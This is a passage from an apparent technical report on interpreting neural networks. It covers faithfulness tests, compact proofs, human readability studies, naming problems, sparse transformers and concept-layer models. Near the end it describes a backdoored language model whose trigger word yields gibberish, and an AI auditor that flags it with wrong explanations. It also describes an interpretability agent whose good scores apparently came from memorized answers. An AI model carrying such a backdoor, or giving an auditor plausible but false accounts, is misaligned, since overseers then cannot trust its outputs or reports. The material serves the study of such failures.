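Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate along the diagonal. Replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" adds 1 to both numbers and gives (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5), which keeps the verb singular. Both results fit a program in which women take plural verbs, but the network has no such rule.

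Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia 1B, a language model that handles English agreement correctly. Rotation alone had some effect, but a strong effect also required stretching two of the rotated dimensions. The same kind of mapping produced a more plausible result in Llama 3.1 8B, where it seemed to find a variable for carrying the one in addition. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so transferring the second sum's carry value to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. These swaps had a high success rate.

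However, removing the dimensions that the mapping had found only lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The researchers could also use the supposed carry variable to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the mapping was linking two unrelated directions. The removal test isn't conclusive, since networks can compensate for missing components, but it is a useful addition to interchange accuracy because removing a variable on which the program depends should affect the model's answers, as swapping it should.

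### Tests on random networks

The results on untrained Pythia models suggest a simple control, running the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the proposed program. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions whose activity seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for testing many regions at once.

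The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film-review sentences. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive at the usual significance threshold, but these correlations would not remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A simple classifier trained on the activations also beat chance. This result is harder to dismiss because random layers still pass on information about the words, which a classifier can use even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

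A result from the trained network should therefore exceed the results from random networks, not just chance. There are other controls besides full randomisation. Resetting a single block tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained network can show whether the finding appears before the ability it is meant to explain. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method can fit arbitrary answers.

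These controls need not take much computing. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest possible with that number. This result would rule out the random versions as an explanation of the score, but it would not show that the proposed program is the only one that fits. Random networks also may not expose a false link such as the one between gender and verbs, because that link uses directions the trained network has learned.

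### Compact proofs

Every test described so far checks a sample of inputs or interventions. A proof can cover all inputs, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to shorten such a proof. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this approach can test any mechanistic explanation, however it was produced.

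Gross and colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks all work in much the same way. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The one-line program "return the largest number" could serve as a surrogate. Since this program is always right, a lower bound on the network's accuracy is also a lower bound on its match accuracy with the program.

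The researchers devised 102 ways to prove such a bound. Brute force runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs. The cubic proof splits the network into its separate paths and shows that checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough. Sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation, for instance that attention depends mainly on a number's size, to group many cases together. These proofs assume worst-case values for whatever the explanation leaves out.

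| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The networks' true accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The guarantees are lower because each proof uses the worst case for everything it doesn't calculate exactly. This gives a stricter faithfulness score, because a vague explanation leaves more room for values that would reduce accuracy. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

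The guarantees hold when all input sequences are equally likely, though the method can handle other distributions. With a little extra work, it can also bound log-loss instead of accuracy, which would suit a probabilistic program better.

The main obstacle is that unexplained errors compound. Suppose 100 small terms each raise or lower a score by 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. In the trained networks, the main component of the matrix that determines attention was about 620 times as large as the next one, so keeping only that component introduces little error. But this matrix is a product of several others, and approximating each of those separately would make the proof shorter. When Gross and colleagues assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the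 total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't compound in a real network. They mention the option of estimating how the errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. That could give a more realistic figure from a short calculation, but the result would no longer be a guarantee.

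## Judging whether people can understand the program

Tests of faithfulness compare the program with the network without involving a human reader. A Python function containing all of the network's weights would pass every one of them, even if no one could understand it. Researchers therefore have to test readability separately, by having people use the program and scoring the results.

### Three ways to test a reader

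In a prediction test, readers see the program and an input and predict the output. For the toy program, they might give the probability of "runs" after "dogs", which is 0.05. In a fault-finding test, researchers change one line and ask readers to find the mistake. In an editing test, readers change the program to achieve a stated effect, and researchers run the edited program.

Suppose a reader is asked to edit the program to remove agreement errors after plural subjects only. Changing the 0.95 to 1 would also remove the errors after singular subjects. The correct edit makes the draw of `agrees` depend on `number`, which leaves "cat run" at 0.03 and lowers "dogs runs" from 0.02 to zero. A reader can pass the prediction test just by following the program line by line, but making this edit requires knowing what each line contributes.

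Researchers should score readers' predictions against the network's outputs as well as the program's. If readers predict the program's answer on 90% of inputs, and the program matches the network on 90%, the readers could match the network on anything from 80% to 100% of inputs, depending on how many of their mistakes cancel the program's. Researchers also need a control group that never sees the program, because any English speaker would expect "runs" after "cat" without it. The most informative inputs are those where the network's output differs from what common sense would predict.

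### How length affects readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested how people use sets of if-then rules. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed 52 to 70 in each, mainly excluding those who failed practice questions. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to describe the food preferences or medicines of invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing an observation would affect the recommendation.

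In sets of 2 to 10 lines, each additional line made correct answers about one second slower. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules, added about six seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the combination was named and defined on a separate line than when it was written out inside the rules. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why the difficulty showed up in the response times.

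The extra effort of reading named concepts is awkward for methods that minimise description length, because those methods turn any fragment that recurs often enough into a named function. But each named concept in the experiment occurred only twice, and participants saw each set of rules briefly. A name may be worth the effort if it occurs fifty times in a program that someone uses for months. It may also help if readers already know the concept, since Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made predictions faster. The experiment is only indirect evidence about concept bottlenecks and similar models, because their concepts come without the exact definitions that these participants had.

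The evidence on decision trees comes from Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of 930. Each participant predicted the yes-or-no output of three models, including a decision tree and a neural network with a hidden layer of only three units, then predicted it again after a small change to the input.

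| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Participants calculated the first output by filling in boxes for the network's arithmetic, which took some of them more than half an hour. For the second output, they could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for new ones, and they did no better than guessing. People can evidently carry out a network's calculations without learning how it responds to a change, so a prediction test should include changes.

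People's accuracy on the trees fell as the number of operations rose. In one of the paper's examples, an input that passes through five levels of a tree takes 17 operations, and one that passes through ten takes 32. The other two models showed no clear trend, possibly because their sizes varied less. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only the neural networks required that many, so the type of model could be the cause instead.

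A longer program gives the reader more chances to make a mistake. A reader who gets each step right 99% of the time will get a 10-step program right 90% of the time, a 42-step program 66% of the time, and a 128-step program 28% of the time. In the audit of clinical models, the analyst's surrogates had a median length of 42 steps and GPT-6 Astra's had a median of 128, if every term counts as a step. A computer can evaluate the terms without mistakes, but a person who needs one for every prediction has learned little from reading the program.

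Layout also affects how well people understand a program. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment in which people interpreted if-then rule sets faster and more accurately than if-then-else lists. A rule in a list applies only if no earlier rule does, so a reader can't consider it alone. Comparisons of tables and trees have had mixed results. Tables led to the best performance in one study, but trees worked better than a hierarchical table for following investment strategies in another.

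The review *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found limited and conflicting evidence on how a model's size affects people's understanding of it, partly because studies measured different things and called them all interpretability. In one study, people rated larger models as more understandable. But in *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people consistently preferred the simpler of two equally good solutions to a packing problem. Ratings and preferences can guide a designer, but they don't show that a person can use the model correctly.

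### Visible workings and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the closest large study to a fault-finding test. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see its coefficients. Every version gave the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups.

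People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, and those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, behind even the groups that saw no coefficients. But seeing the two-feature formula didn't make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see this coefficient corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people had the same result.

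Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload. The difference nearly disappeared when participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula also corrected the mistake better in an experiment where they gave their own estimate first. An auditor could do the same by writing down the expected answer before running the program and having software flag unusual inputs.

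These participants were members of the public estimating prices, and engineers looking for errors in code may do better. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws in the clinical models, but it found them by running queries, so its success isn't evidence that a person could find them by reading. None of the three large user studies asked people to edit a model or predict a probability, so it is still unknown how well people handle a program that makes random choices.

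### Wishful names

In these experiments, the names were right by design. "Bathrooms" meant bathrooms, and Lage and colleagues supplied a dictionary listing, for instance, which foods were grains. The names in a distilled program may be wrong, and a reader who trusts a wrong name can follow every line correctly and still misunderstand the network.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, he wrote, "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is likely to mislead himself most of all. McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage from an essay by Melanie Mitchell, who lists such names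 among the common fallacies in thinking about AI.

The toy program looks like this after the same treatment:

```
G1 = draw(A: 0.6, B: 0.4)
G2 = "cat" if G1 is A, otherwise "dogs"
G3 = draw(yes: 0.95, no: 0.05)
G4 = "runs" if G1 is A and G3 is yes,
     or if G1 is B and G3 is no;
     otherwise "run"
print G2, G4
```

All four sentences keep their probabilities. A reader can still see that one draw determines the subject and influences the verb, and that exceptions are equally likely in both cases. But the code doesn't determine whether G1 stands for grammatical number or for being about a cat.

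### Wentworth's argument

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth extended this worry to whole families of models in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Logical and probabilistic models look clear because their variables have names. In one causal diagram, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.
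2. The mathematics doesn't use the names. The same code could model how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Random strings in place of the names would leave the model's content unchanged.
3. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal variables correspond to in the world.
4. Without the names, finding out what a variable called "tree" tracks is the same problem as finding out what a neuron tracks, and no easier.
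5. Logical and probabilistic models are therefore no more interpretable than neural networks. They may even be more misleading, because a network's unlabelled neurons at least don't tempt anyone to think they know what the parts mean.

The argument is strongest for models learned from data. People who build a small causal diagram by hand choose what each variable measures. But nobody could hand-write a model that does everything a large network does, and the variables a learning algorithm invents have no names until somebody supplies them.

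The second premise is too strong for variables that people measure directly. As one commenter on the post objected, such variables get their names from the data. In a clinical model, "age" is the patient's recorded age, however the model uses it. The same is true of the inputs to the trees that VIPER extracted for Pong, such as the ball's position. The objection doesn't apply to hidden variables, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

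The third premise leaves out structure. Even with neutral names, the toy program implies that one draw influences both words, which researchers can test on the network. In another reply to Wentworth's post, a commenter imagines discovering that a neural network performs Bayesian inference on some enormous probabilistic model. That would be great progress even if nobody could name the model's variables. People who use a probabilistic model directly know this much from the start.

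### Program synthesis and models of the world

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gave a more optimistic reply. In most work on program synthesis, researchers first choose parts that have meanings, and a search then combines them into programs that fit the data. For example, a well-known model from 2015 learns programs for drawing handwritten characters. Another system describes time series using parts such as trends and periodic patterns, so a person can tell from the description whether a series is likely to repeat.

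Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts this for a toy model of handwriting but doubts that it would hold for a model of the whole world. Such a model would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality, and might be a billion times more complicated. Byrnes also asks how anyone would automatically find English names for a leading physicist's intuitions about mathematics.

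Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, argues that programmers face a dilemma. If they write facts about the world directly into the code, it becomes too long to understand, because even "tyres are black" needs exceptions for other colours and for mud. If they write a learning algorithm instead, the algorithm may be short and clear while what it learns is not, as happened with GPT-3.

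Yet Byrnes also thinks Wentworth's title goes too far, and would have preferred one saying that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable too. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the program may still be easier in some technical sense, but in practice nobody can interpret either.

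Some people in the discussion pointed to large symbolic models that are useful and interpretable, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. No single person understands all of either, but engineers can find and change the part they need. Wentworth replied in general terms that variables in large human-written programs also come to represent something other than what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are examples of this. Engineers do find and fix such bugs, but usually with help from colleagues who know what the names were supposed to mean, and nobody has that knowledge about a learned program.

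Byrnes's position fits the surrogates in the earlier sections best. The three-line program for the most frequent letter has almost no parts that need names, so it is reasonable to call it more interpretable than the four-layer network it replaces. The hidden Markov model of GPT-2 large is also a probabilistic model, but it has 4,096 unnamed states. A contributor to *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of a probabilistic programming language, similarly argues that Bayesian models can be completely opaque, but that their authors can choose to write them to be understood.

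### A round trip between code and network

A more recent reply, *Sutra* (Leonhart, 2026), tries to do without names. It presents a programming language whose programs compile into neural networks, so standard methods can train them. A trained number can then go back into the source code, and the new code should compile into a network that behaves like the trained one.

The demonstration used 24 words in three classes. An existing language model turned each word into a vector of 768 numbers, and each class had a learned vector of the same length. The program assigns a word to a class if the word's vector is similar to that class's vector and not to the other two. A learned number, the gain, multiplies every similarity. Training raised accuracy on the 24 words from 33%, which is chance, to 100%. There were no separate test words. Training also raised the gain from 1 to about 1.43, which Leonhart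 wrote into the source code as `1.431431`. The recompiled network's scores differed from the trained network's by at most about 0.0000002.

In an online post in May 2026, Leonhart suggested that this property avoids Wentworth's objection. Anyone can check that the code and the network behave alike without knowing what any variable means, so the result doesn't depend on whether the names are right.

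The premise is true, but it also means the check can't detect a wrong name. The source code calls the vector of the correct class `own` and the others `o0` and `o1`. If someone consistently renamed `own` to `tree`, the code would compile to the same network and match it just as closely. Any test that compares only the code's behaviour with the network's gives the same result whatever the names are. A verified match therefore shows that the code computes the same function as the network, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's question about names. Leonhart's own claim is fairly modest, since it concerns the process a network carries out, not what its representations mean.

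The match is still useful because a proof that the code never gives a certain output also applies to the network, apart from rounding errors. Proofs about most surrogates, including VIPER's repaired tree for Pong, don't carry over in this way.

The demonstration is also much narrower than the idea. Training adjusted the gain and the 2,304 numbers that make up the three class vectors, but only the gain went back into the source code. Accuracy still reached 100% when Leonhart fixed the gain at 1 and trained only the vectors, but it stayed at 33% when the vectors were random and only the gain was trained. The classification therefore depends on the vectors, which remain outside the readable code. Writing them into the code would preserve the match but would give the reader 2,304 unnamed numbers to interpret. The network also began as a Sutra program, so the experiment doesn't show that the method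 could recover code from a network trained in the usual way.

### Checking that a name is right

Testing a name requires comparing the variable with things outside the program. McDermott's advice suggests an easy first step, in which researchers hide the name, show people inputs on which the variable is active and inactive, and ask what it tracks. If most people looking at the variable `boat` answer "water", the name is probably wrong. A second group can then predict the variable's value on new inputs, given only the inputs and the name. Unlike a test with the full code, this shows whether the name alone gives readers the right expectations.

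The choice of inputs matters more than their number. Suppose 10% of photographs show a boat, always on water, and 12% show water. A variable that detects water will agree with the label "boat" on 98% of the photographs. On photographs of empty lakes and of boats on trailers, the two will disagree every time. The subject "cats" plays the same role in the toy example.

Editing an input gives stronger evidence than selecting an existing one. If researchers remove the boat from a photograph but leave the water, the `boat` variable should switch off, and the network's answer should change as the program predicts. Replacing the variable's values with correct human labels, as in the tests for leakage, can show that the variable carries information its name doesn't cover.

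A variable can pass every comparison with human labels even if the network never uses the concept, just as OLMo-2-1B seemed not to use the belief state that a probe could read. Checking whether the network uses the concept requires an interchange intervention on its internals.

If a name misleads people, the fix may be as simple as changing `boat` to `water`. The program's outputs stay the same, so its faithfulness score won't improve, but people should get better at using the program to predict what the network will do with a photograph of an empty lake.

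## What happens as networks grow

Checking a single name such as `boat` takes a few tests, but a program distilled from a large language model could contain hundreds of thousands of names. Whether the methods still work at that size depends on how long the program must be to reach a given level of faithfulness, how many resources it takes to extract, and how hard it is to read.

These quantities don't have to grow together. When Huang and colleagues decompiled networks that name the most frequent letter, the program for a four-layer network was no longer than the one for a one-layer network, but extracting it required pruning a 16-million-line translation. The Python programs for attention heads were easy to produce and fitted the largest model best, but there are still hundreds of them to read. The hidden Markov model of GPT-2 large took less than a day to extract but is far too long to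 read.

Developers usually build larger networks so that they can do more, and a faithful surrogate has to represent every additional skill or fact.

### No whole language model so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a readable probabilistic program that can stand in for a whole large language model. The closest attempts make much of the computation readable for one prompt at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Circuit Tracer, which keeps the network's own attention but replaces every feedforward layer with a transcoder whose features can also write to later layers. It produces a separate graph for each prompt, showing the active features and their influence on one another. People often have to prune or group the connections before they can make sense of them.

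Barez and colleagues report that a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. The components left out may handle edge cases, which auditors are often looking for. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also describes existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

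### The argument from stored facts

Surrogates for language models are likely to be long, partly because the models store many facts. One grammar rule can replace thousands of example sentences, but no rule gives people's birth dates. Suppose a network can give the birth dates of a million people, spread evenly over a century. Each date is one of 36,525 possibilities and takes about 15.2 bits, so a program that reproduces them all needs about 1.9 megabytes for the dates alone, whatever language it is written in.

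Leaving the dates out makes the surrogate less faithful. If the network is certain of a date and the surrogate spreads its probability evenly over the days of the century, the KL divergence for that question is ln 36,525, or 10.5 nats. Storing the date also takes 10.5 nats, so the entry shortens the total description if the question occurs at least twice in the sample.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a network can store. They trained small GPT-style transformers on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities, and therefore contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The researchers measured how many fewer bits they needed to encode the strings with the trained network's help. This saving stopped growing once the network was full. A network with 6.86 million parameters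 stored up to 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. The overall estimate was about 3.6 bits per parameter, which gives the following comparison for a network with 8 billion parameters:

```
8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes
1 million lines of code × 50 bytes                  = 50 megabytes
```

If such a network were full of information that no rule could compress, a faithful surrogate would be as long as 72 million lines of code. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take ten years.

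The 3.6 gigabytes is an extrapolation, because the largest network in the capacity experiments had only 20 million parameters. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites about 2 bits per parameter from experiments with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits for another family of small transformers. These figures would give 2 and 0.8 gigabytes. Even 0.8 gigabytes is about 16 times the size of a million lines of code.

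Capacity is also an upper bound on what a network stores, and a network trained on ordinary text may not use all of its capacity for facts. The measured 3.6 bits is a lower bound on capacity, since the networks may not have stored the strings as efficiently as possible. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they retained less about particular passages and learned more general patterns.

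Networks can still hold the facts despite this shift, because the measure of memorisation excludes whatever a larger reference model, trained on much more text, also predicts. A famous person's birth date would therefore count as general knowledge, although a surrogate would still have to store it. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, earlier work found that the capacity for facts grows in proportion to model size, and estimated that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters.

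### A short program with a large table

The usual reply is that a long program can still be easy to understand if most of it is a look-up table. The birth dates could go into a program like this:

```
person = the name in the question
if person is in birth_dates:  answer = draw(birth_dates[person])
otherwise:                    answer = a random date in the last century
```

Here `birth_dates` holds the network's probabilities for each person. A reader can understand the program in a minute, just as people can use a phone book without reading all of it. The program's length depends mostly on the number of table entries, but the effort needed to understand it depends on the number of rules and kinds of table. So the stored-facts argument is strong evidence that a faithful surrogate would be long, but much weaker evidence that it would be incomprehensible.

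The reply works only if the information in the network has the form of a table. A network might give one birth date when asked in English and another when asked in French, or rank someone born in 1950 as older than someone born in 1940. A faithful program would then need separate entries for different wordings, or rules for when the answers conflict. The table's columns also need correct names, so Wentworth's objection applies here too.

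Some skills may not be expressible as short rules or tables. Goworek and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it any images or tools. It designed detectors for strokes and loops, and the resulting networks classified 50% of digits correctly on average. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%. This suggests that describing in words what digits look like leaves out much of what a trained network uses. It doesn't rule out a readable program for digits, because Astra had to work without data.

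### Training transformers with few connections

Developers can train a network to be readable from the start, instead of making it readable after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to follow.

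The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, fixing every other part at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons, and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

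Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than just finding a small circuit, because the researchers used their explanation to predict a failure that common sense would not suggest.

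Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Larger sparse models had a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and regards having to train a new model as a disadvantage of the method.

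The tests covered a small part of what the models do. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and explained them by hand, spending roughly a day on each. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person 40 years. Gao and colleagues measured interpretability mainly by circuit size, which they acknowledge doesn't fully capture whether people can understand a circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

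A sparse model trained from scratch is also not a surrogate for an existing network. To make a surrogate, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense four-layer model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the two models share some usable variables, but they don't show that the sparse model could replace the dense one.

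### Follow-up work in 2026

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as before, but the circuits could misrepresent the model. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that continues sentences about women with "when" and sentences about men with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned this meaningless rule. A circuit for a real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

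A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The examples used to find the circuit all had two people of different genders, so two rules gave the right pronoun. The first was to match the gender of the first name, and the second was to pick the opposite gender from the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the extracted circuits followed the second rule and failed on these same-gender sentences.

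Drori attributes the problem to the search for small circuits rather than to sparse training. The search in these experiments set deleted parts to zero. Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average activations, which Drori thinks may be more faithful. The results therefore don't refute the OpenAI circuits, but any such circuit needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to find it.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights across ordinary text instead of circuits for chosen tasks. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write Python functions describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted". To test a function, they put the weight back only where the function applied. The function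 passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, putting the weight back everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the function applied to no more than half the text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each model still lack a reliable description. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The experiment covered weights in the feedforward layers.

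Another way to avoid the extra compute that sparse training requires is to start from an ordinary pretrained model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used, and it worked on Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, one matrix at a time. They replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, where they had to retrain the non-zero values to correct accumulated errors. Their main tests measured predictions and the number of connections in a circuit, so it is unclear whether people could understand the units throughout a model.

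### A large language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model with readable variables. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes the model, which has a concept layer between a transformer and the final step that scores possible words. The layer converts the transformer's output vector into activations for many concepts, each with its own learned vector. It then adds these learned vectors, weighted by their activations, and passes only the sum to the final step.

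Every word's score is therefore a sum of contributions from concepts. Suppose the concept "legal" adds 2 to the score of "court" at full activation. At an activation of 0.9, it contributes 1.8. Switching the concept off makes "court" about six times less likely relative to any word the concept doesn't affect, since e^1.8 is about 6. This calculation is exact, while sparse autoencoders provide approximations.

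Ismail and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at three sizes, with and without a concept layer. Average accuracy on five standard benchmarks was nearly the same either way. Validation loss and benchmark error also fell at similar rates as computation increased, with a small constant penalty for the concept layer. These results support the claim that the layer preserves ordinary scaling on these measures, but they don't establish that the penalty would be the same for other tasks or much larger models.

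*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; updated March 2026) describes the released model, Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model has about 33,000 concepts with labels supplied during training, about 100,000 that it learned on its own, and a residual component. Suppressing selected concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, which shows that people can use the concept layer to change the model's behaviour.

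Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted connections throughout the network, which adds more overhead than restricting only the last step, as Guide Labs did. In Guide Labs' model, an ordinary transformer with billions of parameters still computes the concept activations. A reader can find out that "legal" raised the score of "court", but not how the network classified the passage as legal. Replacing the transformer with a readable program would still require decompilation.

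The tests of the concepts also have gaps. Ismail and colleagues measured how well the concept layer detects labels, how strongly each concept favours particular words, and how independent the known concepts are from the remaining information. These measures stayed steady or improved with size. But the labels mark only whether a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. If the layer gives "legal" a probability of 0.5 at each of three tokens, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the label doesn't identify which token was responsible. A high detection score therefore doesn't confirm the explanation of an individual word.

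These measures also do not rule out leakage. Replacing the predicted concepts with correct ones would help reveal it. Ismail and colleagues report no test of whether readers can predict the model's outputs from its concepts.

### AI systems as readers

People may not need to read a long program themselves if AI systems can extract it, search it and answer questions about it. This would help greatly with a look-up table that has millions of entries, and would reduce the time spent on jobs such as explaining individual circuits. But people would need evidence that the AI system's account is correct.

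A correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters and told it that one was poisoned. A trigger word made that model produce gibberish. Astra could read the weights but not run any code. It never found the trigger, but it identified the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers had added the poison afterwards, it was right in 7 of 10 attempts, a score consistent with guessing.

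In the first case, Astra noticed that some rare tokens had been trained in only one of the models and mistook them for the trigger, though they probably came from the gibberish. In the second, it usually concluded, also wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early. An auditor who checked only the verdict would have missed these errors. In a harder test with small add-ons to a language model, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases but never worked out what it did.

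Comparing an AI system's explanations with published ones is not a reliable test either. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to build an agent that proposed roles for the parts of known circuits and designed experiments to test those proposals. On six tasks, its explanations seemed competitive with those of human experts. However, the model appeared to have memorized the published answer for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. The agent did not do consistently better when it designed experiments than when it was given a fixed set of results.

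The human answers could also be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. They propose a test that needs no human answer. If two components do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the network.

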